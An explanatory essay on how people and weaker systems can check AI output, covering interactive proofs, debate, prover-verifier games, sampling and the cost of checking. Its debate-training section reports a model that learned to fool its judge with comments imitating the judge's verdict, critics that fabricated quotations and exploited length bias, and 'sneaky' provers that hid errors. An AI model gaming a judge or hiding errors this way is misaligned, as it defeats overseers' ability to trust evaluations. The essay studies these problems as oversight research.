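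A contributor's experience with a project doesn't seem to determine how carefully their changes are reviewed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects closed most AI-assisted changes without explicit review. Projects approved AI-assisted changes faster from outsiders than from core members, the reverse of the pattern for changes written without AI.

Monperrus, a software researcher, argues that people should stop trying to keep up with AI output. A model drafts fifty papers in the time a careful reader needs for one, so he expects human review to turn into rubber-stamping and thinks only other AI systems can do the checking. The figures from He's company fit his prediction about human review, but his case for relying on AI reviewers is weaker. An AI reviewer can easily match the speed of an AI author, but it may also share the author's mistakes, and nobody will find out if no person reads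 any of the code.

### When good writing stops being a clue

Busy readers have long used shortcuts. For example, a mathematician could often put aside an amateur's proof of a famous conjecture within a minute because it used odd notation or explained trivial steps at length. Terence Tao told Live Science that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and would emphasise the wrong things, but that "AI has broken that signal".

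Some made-up numbers show how useful good writing was as a sign that a proof was correct. Suppose a fifth of the proofs that reach a journal are correct, and that 90 percent of the correct ones are well written but only 10 percent of the wrong ones are. A well-written proof then has a 69 percent chance of being correct. If every author has a model polish the text, the editor can no longer use good writing to judge correctness, and the chance goes back to 20 percent. The editor has to read in full proofs that he or she could once have rejected at a glance.

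A proof can also be correct without a readable explanation. The Riemann proof of November 2026 came with almost none, and it is almost certainly correct.

AI models still sometimes write badly. Both researchers who graded the AI-written papers for Kirgis and colleagues complained about the prose, which one called "dense and heavily hedged", even though the agents had already rewritten the papers once to make them clearer. Those readers would have been right to take the style as a warning. But a model has far fewer chances to lose track of its argument in a short proof or a one-page answer, so readers can't count on bad prose as a warning there.

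OpenAI's 722 manuscripts show how much reading human checking can require. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them a day after releasing them. One contained a sign error, and the other two relied on its result. Of the remaining 719 main results, 300 had a formal version in Lean. If an expert needed two days for each of the other 419, checking them all would take more than three working years. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, objects that such checking is unpaid labour on texts that may not have been written for people to read.

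### Whether the question was answered

Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. One question was about controlling the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running models, and computing time for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

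The agents ran hundreds of experiments, faked nothing, fixed their own technical problems, and dropped attractive claims when the results went against them. But in the second project, the agent tested several signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal of that kind was useful. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this a huge leap from a few failed attempts.

The agents had sent their drafts to several AI reviewers, who noticed the same weakness and many of the flaws that the human graders later raised. But the reviewers listed the fatal problems alongside many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats, which made individual statements easier to defend but left the research question unanswered. Someone who checked such a paper claim by claim could approve nearly every sentence and still miss that the paper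 hadn't answered its question.

The human graders knew which problem mattered most. They could also see what was missing, because they had spent months on the same question and knew what earlier work had shown and which experiments a convincing answer would need. Few people who check AI answers know the subject that well.

The comparison is limited because the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues also can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way, but newer models may do better.

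People also have to decide which questions deserve the effort. In a lecture at Caltech in October 2026, Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends in mathematics. He compared open problems to lighthouses, which help people navigate but are not their destination. On that view, a correct proof may matter less than what mathematicians would have learned from failed attempts to find one, and checking the proof cannot measure what they missed.

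## Checking an answer that is beyond the checker

The researchers who graded the agents' papers had spent months on the same questions. Nobody will have that advantage when checking a system whose work no person can follow. Theorists of interactive proofs have studied how a weaker checker can test a stronger prover since the 1980s, and they found that a few random questions can sometimes make up for the difference in ability.

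### A random question about a matrix product

Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices (grids of numbers) by the school method takes a billion multiplications, but in the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the product with far fewer.

Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). An assistant claims that their product is C, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50. To multiply a matrix by a list of numbers, the checker multiplies each row by the list, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The check then runs as follows:

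1. The checker draws a random list of zeros and ones, say (1, 1).
2. It multiplies B by the list, which gives (11, 15), and then A by (11, 15), which gives (41, 93).
3. It multiplies C by the list, which gives (41, 94).
4. The two results differ, so C is not the product.

If the checker had drawn (1, 0), both results would have been (19, 43) and the checker would have missed the error. But for any wrong product, at least half of the possible lists reveal the error. If an entry in C is wrong, the lists can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in the position that multiplies that entry. Switching that position from 0 to 1 changes the two results by different amounts, so the results can agree for at most one list in each pair.

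After 20 independent draws, a wrong product has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing, while a correct product always passes. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the 20 draws take at most 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

The checker must draw the list after the assistant has committed to C, because an assistant given the list in advance could put its errors wherever the list has a zero. As long as the draws stay unpredictable, training a model against this checker can't teach the model to make errors that the checker reliably misses, because every wrong product fails on at least half of the possible draws.

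### The sum-check protocol

The *sum-check protocol*, by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, applies the same idea over several rounds of questions. It checks a claim about the sum of a polynomial's values. Take

g(x, y) = xy + 2x + 1,

where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four values are 1, 1, 3 and 4, and the prover claims that they sum to 9. Both sides calculate modulo 101, which means that they keep only the remainder after dividing by 101.

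1. The prover adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x open. This gives (2X + 1) + (3X + 1), so it sends 5X + 2.
2. The checker puts in 0 and 1 for X and gets 2 + 7 = 9, as claimed. The prover could have made up a polynomial that passes this test, so the checker continues.
3. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 30. Since 5 × 30 + 2 = 152, which leaves 51, the prover now has to show that g(30, 0) + g(30, 1) = 51.
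4. The prover sends g(30, Y), which is 30Y + 61. The checker puts in 0 and 1 and gets 61 + 91 = 152, which again leaves 51.
5. The checker picks a second random number, say 7. The prover's polynomial gives 30 × 7 + 61 = 271, which leaves 69. The checker works out g(30, 7) from the original formula, also gets 69, and accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 10. It can't send 5X + 2, because the checker would get 9. It might send 6X + 2, which gives 2 + 8 = 10. But 6X + 2 and 5X + 2 have the same value only at X = 0, so unless the checker picks 0, the prover has another false claim to defend in the next round. If the checker picks 30, the prover must show that two values with a sum of 51 add up to 81. It can send another false line, but that line agrees with the true one at no more than one point, and at any other point the checker will detect the error by calculating g itself.

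The prover therefore has one chance in 101 of escaping in the first round and, if that fails, one in 101 in the second. Its total chance is 1 − (100/101)², or just under 2 percent. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024), a paper on proving the protocol's soundness by machine, gives the general bound as the number of variables times the degree, divided by the size of the number system. The bound is 4/101 if "degree" means the total degree of g, which is 2, and 2/101 if it means the highest power of any single variable, which is 1.

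The checker must also reject any polynomial whose degree is too high. Otherwise, a dishonest prover could send a degree-100 polynomial that gives the false sum but agrees with the true polynomial at 100 of the 101 possible points.

Adding up four numbers directly would have been easier, but the protocol's advantage grows quickly with the number of variables. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) explains that the protocol reduces a claim about 2ᴺ values to one value at a random point. With 30 variables, there are over a billion values to add, but the checker needs only 30 rounds. Each message is short because, as *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013) notes, a polynomial of degree *d* can be written as *d* + 1 numbers. If no variable has a power above 1 and the prime has 19 digits instead of three, a false sum passes the check with a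 probability of less than one in 10¹⁶.

The protocol can also check that a formula is unsatisfiable, for which nobody knows short certificates in general. The condition "a or b or not-c", for example, becomes the polynomial 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)c, which is 1 if the assignment meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying the polynomials for all the conditions gives a polynomial whose sum over every assignment is the number of satisfying assignments. For the eight-condition formula discussed earlier, the prover would claim that this sum is 0. Each of the four variables occurs in six conditions, so the prover sends four polynomials of degree 6. With a prime near one million, the checker accepts a false claim with a probability of at most about 24 in a million.

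### What IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem require

*IP* is the class of yes/no questions whose "yes" answers a prover can establish by answering random questions from a polynomial-time checker. *PSPACE* is the class of questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and coNP, because a program can try every possible certificate in turn, reusing the same memory. Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE, published in 1992, means that a fast checker can verify the answer to any question in PSPACE with an arbitrarily small probability of error.

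The *PCP theorem* (for "probabilistically checkable proof"), also from the early 1990s, shows that a checker doesn't have to read all of a written proof. Certificates for every problem in NP can be encoded, still at polynomial length, so that the checker reads the claim and then only a fixed number of bits of the certificate, in randomly chosen places, however long the certificate is. The checker always accepts a correctly encoded certificate for a true claim. If the claim is false, it rejects at least half the time, whatever the prover has written.

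A PCP encoding spreads any error over a large part of the text, so checking a few random places is likely to reveal it. By contrast, if one line in an ordinary 17-million-line proof is false, someone who reads three random lines has about one chance in six million of finding it. The text also has to stay fixed while the checker reads, since a prover that could rewrite it after each question could make every answer fit.

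Neither theorem makes AI answers in general easy to check. Both apply only to formal claims, and a claim about when Anna Holm was born can't be checked by summing a polynomial. Both also require a prover that can do the necessary computation. To show by sum-check that a formula with 100 variables is unsatisfiable, a prover using the direct method would have to add 2¹⁰⁰ values, which takes as long as trying every assignment.

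### Proofs that a program ran

Cryptographers have turned these ideas into *succinct proofs of computation*, short files showing that a certain program, run on a certain input, produced a certain output. A cryptographic function often replaces the checker's random choices, so nobody has to question the prover live and anyone can check the same file. Such a proof can be trusted only if the prover lacks the computing power to break the cryptography.

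Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used this technique on Lean proofs in *microLean and macroLean*, a project report from an MIT course. They ran nanoda, one of the checkers from the Riemann audit, inside a system that produces such files. For three very simple theorems, such as n + m = m + n, producing the file took 15 to 19 minutes and verifying it took about 0.3 seconds. Lean itself checked the original proofs in one to three milliseconds, so verifying the file took at least 100 times as long as checking the proof directly.

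The files reveal nothing about the proof except that it exists, so a security researcher could prove that a flaw is real without publishing an attack. Each file was about four kilobytes and took about the same time to verify, whatever the theorem. The method might save a reader time on a proof that takes hours to check directly, if somebody else produces the file.

According to Wang and colleagues, their file certifies only that a program with a certain fingerprint ran without errors on an input with a certain fingerprint, and that the input contained a certain theorem. It doesn't show that the program is free of bugs. They recount that Google published a proof of this kind to show that it knew a faster quantum method for breaking a common form of encryption. The security firm Trail of Bits found bugs in Google's checking code and used them to create a valid proof that it knew an even faster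 method, although it didn't.

A correct program can also give a false answer about the world. A proof file could show that the assistant compared every route through the 12 cities, but not that the distances it used were right. A company could in principle prove that its model returned "1871" when asked for Holm's birth year. That would show that nobody had edited the answer or used a smaller model, but the parish register might still give another year.

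### Why debate adds a second prover

Many tasks mix calculation with questions that only a person or an outside source can answer. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of a long legal contract in which every passage must meet a human reader's standards. Ordinary interactive proofs don't work here. In the sum-check example, the checker had to calculate g(30, 7), although the claim was only about zeros and ones. A formula has a value at such points, but a lawyer who can judge whether a clause is acceptable can't judge a clause "between" two others. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single-prover method can work for every computation of this kind.

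In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI models defend opposing answers and a human or a weaker model decides who is right. Suppose one model adds up a million payments and writes down the running total after each. The other can point to row 612,408 and say that the total there is wrong. The judge can then check that one addition without checking the other 999,999. If the judge agrees with the objection, the first model loses.

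*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits the judge has to read. One model writes out the result of every step in a calculation made of simple yes/no operations, and the other names one step to dispute. For a calculation with *s* steps, the judge reads log₂ *s* bits to identify the disputed step, one bit for its result and two for its inputs. For a million steps, this is about 23 bits. The count leaves out the effort of understanding the disputed step, which is small for an addition but may be large for a clause in a contract.

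Debate can settle the same class of problems as interactive proofs with one prover. In NP, the prover makes one move, supplying a certificate. In a debate the models take turns, so a claim is true if its defender can answer every possible reply until the judge can see that it has won. Deciding who can force a win in a game of polynomial length is a typical PSPACE problem, and Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that perfect debaters can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. Unlike IP = PSPACE, this result still holds when some steps need human judgement, because the disputed step can be one of those judgements.

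The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, but real models do not. Chen and colleagues point out that debate also needs two equally able models, at least one of which argues for the truth. Debate gives a model a reason to argue for the truth only if lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

### Arguments whose flaw no debater can find

A dishonest debater may be able to hide an error where even an equally able opponent can't find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this *obfuscated arguments problem* with prime numbers. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes, but one debater claims that it is prime. That debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, so they know that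 one of these claims is false. To win, the honest debater has to say which one, and that would mean finding a factor. If it guesses a range, the dishonest debater divides that range into smaller ones, and the honest debater faces the same problem again.

(In this case the judge could run the quick test too, but a judge may have no such test for a long argument about software or medicine.) The problem also arose unplanned in earlier debate experiments.

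*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) responds by limiting the work an honest debater must do. Defending a correct answer should take little more effort than finding it, and the number of human judgements should stay fixed however long the computation is. A person might therefore read a fixed number of sentences from a contract of any length. Google DeepMind has used Lean to formalise one of the main theorems, which allows for human judges who don't always give the same answer.

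The debaters have to write out the whole argument, down to steps that a person could judge. The false claim about the 600-digit number then fails because nobody can write out a separate check of every possible factor. The drawback is that an honest programmer would also have to document how and why every piece of a large program works, including pieces that nobody questions.

*Prover–estimator debate* avoids writing everything out by letting the second debater, the estimator, be unsure. The prover divides its claim into parts, and the estimator states how probable each part is. The prover then picks a part whose estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller parts until a person can judge one directly. The prover gains only if the estimate was wrong in the direction it named, and gains more for larger errors.

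Suppose the prover divides the possible factors of the 600-digit number, up to its square root, into ten ranges. One range contains a factor, but neither side knows which. The estimator can give each range a 10 percent chance of containing it while still saying that the number isn't prime. The prover will probably pick a range without a factor, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If it divides that range into ten again, the error falls to one point. So the estimator doesn't have to find the factor, and the prover gains almost nothing from hiding it.

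Under this method, an honest prover can be sure of winning only if it can answer every smaller question that comes up and the argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so an argument from the majority has a ρ of 4. An argument that fails if any one of its ten parts is false has a ρ of 10.

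The prover's guaranteed reward shrinks as 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where *d* is the number of rounds after the first. The method therefore works better for conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence than for mathematical proofs, which one false step can invalidate. If the only available argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a true claim. An honest estimator can still defeat false claims in that case, at least on average, but the bound on its work includes a factor of 2 to the power of 3*q*, where *q* is the number of parts per round. This factor is about a billion for ten parts.

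The main theorem in an earlier version of the 2025 paper was wrong because of its definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected the mistake, and the paper now lists them as co-authors.

Chen and colleagues return to a single prover for computations whose result stays the same even if a small share of the human judgements behind it change, say 5 percent. The checker then tests a random sample of those judgements. If more than 5 percent are false, 90 random checks have a 99 percent chance of finding an error, whether there are a thousand judgements or a million. The contract doesn't fit this condition well, because a single ruinous clause can make the whole contract unacceptable.

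### Experiments with debate

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't see. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues reported weaker results on tasks such as mathematics and coding where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate's advantage in the story experiments may therefore have come partly from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked, which is easier than helping a judge reason.

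*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on tasks where the judge could see everything. A stronger model answered programming problems or visual logic puzzles and argued for its answer. In the debate version, a critic could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1 on correct and incorrect answers.

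| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone by debater / judge | Change from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | +15.7 |

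The small changes in the second and third rows could be due to chance. In the other three pairs, the judges' false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, mainly because the critic gave them something concrete to check, such as an input on which a program failed. With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. This rule is still a hypothesis because it is based on only five pairs. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a user can get most of the benefit from a single critique.

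*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 507 people. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, and about half the participants started with a false general belief about their subject. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. The table also includes two model judges with no assigned beliefs.

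| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The gain for people is encouraging, but they were still wrong about two times in five. Some of the gain may be chance, because the debate group started well below 50 percent, and people who changed their minds at random would have moved towards 50. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

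Voting helped more than discussion did. When people discussed a debate after reading it, their accuracy stayed about the same, at 62 to 63 percent. In discussions among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a copy with a correct minority view gave it up 26 percent of the time, while a copy with a wrong one corrected it only 18 percent of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

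Some researchers also use "debate" for a discussion in which models reach a joint verdict without a separate judge. *SLMJury* (2026) tested this with small models that marked answers as right or wrong. No discussion did better than its best member working alone, and the best discussion was 0.8 points worse. That result is weak evidence about debates in which the debaters argue for an outcome and a separate judge decides.

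### Training with debate

Debate was originally meant for training models, which these experiments did not do. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. One run rewarded the model for solutions that the judge accepted. In another, the model also played a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

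Without a critic, the model learned to deceive the judge by adding comments to its solutions that imitated the judge's verdict. About 90 percent of its solutions did this by 30 percent of the way through training. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed high much longer. A run that trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap in peak accuracy. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key couldn't tell when to stop training.

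The critic also exploited the judge's preference for long texts. Without a word limit, its objections grew longer until it won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution and put its accusations in bold type. Adding a round of replies from the solver made the weakened judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic still learned to win with spurious objections.

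Finding an error was also much easier for the critic than convincing the judge of it. A critic trained using correct answers learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly at persuading the judge.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

A developer can also train the prover to write solutions that a weak checker can easily follow. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) describes such an experiment with school mathematics, prompted by a problem with training a model only to get the right answers. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging that model's solutions as when judging those of a less heavily trained model.

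OpenAI paired a strong model with a verifier that had used about a thousandth of the computing in its initial training. Training alternated between two steps:

1. The verifier learned to predict which of the strong model's solutions were correct.
2. The strong model learned to play two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. As a "sneaky" prover, it earned them for wrong solutions that did.

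The verifier then trained on the sneaky solutions, so the same trick stopped working in the next round. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36, an easy mistake to catch. By the third round, it had changed Shawna's age to 3 × 5 = 15 and correctly calculated that 5 × 15 = 75. A reader who checked only the multiplication would have accepted this answer.

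Training stopped when the sneaky prover could no longer fool the verifier. People could still judge the helpful prover's solutions accurately, but that prover's accuracy had improved only half as much as when it was trained only to give correct answers. OpenAI tested the method on one set of problems. Training also required the correct answer to each problem, which a developer wouldn't have for questions nobody can yet solve.

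## Deciding how much checking to pay for

Nobody has time to use the best of these methods on every claim. A simple rule is to keep checking as long as the next check is expected to save more time than it takes. The expected saving is the chance that the check catches an error, multiplied by the time that catching it saves. If a wrong figure takes 10 minutes to correct in a draft and 600 minutes to sort out after publication, catching it early saves 590 minutes. A five-minute check with a 2 percent chance of catching such an error is worth doing, because it saves about 12 minutes on average. If the chance is only 0.5 percent, the check saves about 3 minutes on average, which is less than it takes.

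### How long to keep looking

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a person should spend on a draft that may contain one error. Let *q* be the chance that the draft is wrong, κ the average number of minutes needed to find an error that is there, *R* the cost of repairing it now, and *c* its cost if it slips through. Lijo assumes that the chance of missing an error falls exponentially the longer the reader looks. At the start, each minute finds an error with a probability of about *q*/κ and saves *c* − *R* minutes when it does, so checking pays only if

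*q* > κ / (*c* − *R*).

With κ at 5 minutes and the costs in the example above, the threshold is 0.85 percent. The reader should spend about 12 minutes on a draft with a 10 percent chance of error and about 50 seconds on one with a 1 percent chance. In both cases, 0.85 percent of drafts still contain an error when they go out, because further checking would cost more than it would be expected to save. In this model, a better AI system saves checking time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until its error rate falls below the threshold.

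Trusting the system too much loses more time than trusting it too little. A reader who thinks it errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes of work per draft but loses 33.5 minutes once the missed errors are counted. A reader who thinks it errs ten times as often as it does loses 7 minutes. The exact figures depend on the exponential assumption. Lijo also ran an experiment in which a model checked AI-written briefs, each with nine figures to check. When the instructions gave a tenth of the true error rate, the model checked seven fewer figures, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, up from none.

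A check is worth nothing if no result would change what the user does next. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) includes a scenario in which testing a source's reliability costs 0.30 and lowers the expected loss by only 0.046. Six of the seven models in the study bought the test anyway.

The person checking may also have less to lose than the employer. In an example from *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. A worker who does exactly as much checking as is best for themselves can therefore still check too little for the employer.

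### A cheap check before an expensive one

The *base rate* is the share of claims that are false before anyone checks them. A checker's *sensitivity* is the share of false claims it flags, which is one minus its false acceptance rate, and its *specificity* is the share of true claims it passes. (Some authors, including those behind *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), use the two words the other way round, because they count a correct answer as the "positive" case.)

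Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false, and a cheap checker has a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. It flags 125 claims, of which 80 are false and 45 are true. Of the 875 claims it doesn't flag, 20 (2.3 percent) are false. If a person needs ten minutes per claim, reviewing only the flagged claims takes 1,250 minutes, compared with 10,000 minutes for all 1,000.

Whether this is worth it depends on the base rate and the cost of a missed error. The table uses the same checker throughout, leaves out the checker's own cost, and assumes that the human reviewer is always right.

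| Base rate | Claims flagged, of 1,000 | False claims among those passed | Review minutes per error found, flagged claims | Review minutes per error found, passed claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 51 | 0.02% | 634 | about 47,500 |
| 1% | 58 | 0.2% | 72 | about 4,700 |
| 10% | 125 | 2.3% | 16 | 438 |
| 30% | 275 | 8.3% | 11 | 121 |
| 50% | 425 | 17.4% | 11 | 58 |

At a base rate of 10 percent, if each missed error wastes two hours, the reviewer should check only the flagged claims. If each wastes ten hours, the 20 missed errors waste 12,000 minutes, more than the 8,750 minutes needed to review the passed claims. The reviewer should then read everything, so flagging saves no time. If each missed error wastes two hours, reading everything becomes worthwhile at a base rate of about 30 percent. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, even the flagged claims aren't worth reviewing when a missed error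 wastes ten hours, because finding one takes 634 minutes and saves only 600.

Staging also makes the reviewer's job easier. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that very accurate output can cost more to check because people overlook rare errors, as they did in Wolfe's image-search experiment. If 10 percent of all claims are false, 64 percent of the flagged claims are false, so the reviewer is no longer looking for rare errors. If 1 percent of all claims are false, only 14 percent of the flagged claims are.

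The base rate is usually unknown, but a user who knows the checker's error rates can estimate it from the share of claims flagged. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula, which in the terms used here is

base rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 10 percent.

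The error rates have to describe the whole process, including what happens after the checker finds something. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an assistant that takes orders for a coffee brand. Its automatic quality check flagged none of 100 conversations in which people found 23 distinct defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the model behind the check noted a suspected bug in 125. But the developers had set the check to fail only when the assistant crashed or broke a fixed rule, so the notes had no effect. With no claims flagged and a sensitivity near zero, the formula can't recover the true rate.

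The order in which you run automatic methods affects the cost. Suppose one method costs 1 cent per claim and settles 60 percent of claims, and another costs 10 cents and settles 90 percent. Starting with the 1-cent method costs an average of 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 cents per claim, while the reverse order costs 10.1. Prices can differ by much more than this. MBZUAI's *The cost of truth* (2025) reports that the FIRE fact-checker cost 766 times less with a small model than with a leading reasoning model, though it was less accurate.

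Jayasekara and Trummer's CEDAR tries each of its methods on a sample of the claims, then calculates the order of methods and number of retries that should reach the user's accuracy target at the lowest cost. This works only if CEDAR can tell when a method has failed, but it stops searching when a result is about the right size, even if the result is wrong.

### Checking a sample

A publisher with 50,000 similar claims may only want to know whether the error rate is acceptable. If 1 percent of the claims are wrong, the chance that *n* random ones contain no error is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 percent at *n* = 299. So if a reviewer checks 299 random claims and finds no errors, the publisher can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. At ten minutes per claim, checking the sample takes about 50 hours. The required sample size is the same for a million claims.

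"95 percent confidence" means that a collection with an error rate of 1 percent or more would pass this test at most 5 percent of the time. A test that allows one error needs 473 claims, and the publisher has to choose the test before seeing any results. A reviewer who catches only 80 percent of errors needs 373 claims instead of 299. The claims that the cheap checker passed need to be sampled too. A user who reads 130 of those 875 claims at random has a better than 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20 errors, and so learning that the checker misses some.

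Sampling is much weaker evidence about rare errors. Ruling out an error rate of 0.1 percent requires checking 2,995 claims and finding no errors, which takes about 500 hours. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a safety test of 520 prompts. A model that responds harmfully once in 1,000 prompts has a 59 percent chance of passing without a failure, and one that does so once in 2,000 has a 77 percent chance, so a clean result hardly distinguishes them. If both rates were ten times higher, the safer model would be almost 14 times as likely to pass, and a clean result would be good evidence that the model tested was the safer one.

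This limit matters most when a single error is disastrous. If a hospital's assistant recommends a lethal dose once in 100,000 answers, a sample of 299 answers will miss the problem 99.7 percent of the time. Over a million answers, about ten patients would receive that advice. Instead of relying on a low average error rate, the hospital should have a pharmacist check every dose or compare every dose with a fixed table of maximum doses.

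Researchers can sometimes measure how often a rare failure happens by first making it more common. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs of a model typically produce no failures, which shows only that the rate is probably below 0.15 percent. Its method alters the model so that it fails more often, then uses those failures to estimate the original rate.

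Errors may also be concentrated in a kind of claim that a random sample rarely includes. Suppose 1 percent of an assistant's claims are about doses and half of those are wrong, while everything else is right. The overall error rate is 0.5 percent, and a random sample of 299 claims has a 22 percent chance of containing no errors. A random sample of just five dose claims would have a 97 percent chance of containing at least one. A checker should therefore take a separate sample from each kind of claim that could do serious harm.

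Real failures do cluster on particular inputs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues tested small models on many versions of the same school mathematics problems. On one problem about coloured balls, about 82 percent of a model's errors came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. By concentrating on inputs that tended to cause failures, and correcting for this in the calculation, they could estimate the failure rate as precisely as uniform sampling with up to 156 times fewer runs.

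### Retrying until an answer passes

Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly once in 1,000 attempts, and a checker accepts every right answer and 1 percent of wrong ones. Of 1,000 answers, it accepts the right one and about ten wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right about 9 percent of the time. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they don't change that percentage. To raise it to 95 percent, the checker could accept only about one in 19,000 wrong answers. A proof assistant's kernel avoids this limit because, barring bugs, it accepts no invalid proofs.

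*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that the more attempts a problem needs before one passes, the more likely that pass is false. If a checker accepts every right answer and 1 percent of wrong ones, about 4 percent of passes are false when one answer in five passes, and about half are false when one in 50 passes. When only one in 100 passes, false acceptances alone can explain all the passes.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured how much retrying helps when the tests are imperfect. Models retried short programming problems until a solution passed a basic set of tests, and the researchers then checked the solutions with a much larger set. For some weaker models, the solutions that passed the basic tests were right less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries would let those models catch up.

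Stroebl and colleagues also asked when a user should give up. They gave one point for a correct solution and deducted points for a wrong one that passed the check. With a four-point deduction, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even if computing was free. Later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where solutions that pass are more often wrong. If the deduction is large enough, the best choice is to make no attempts.

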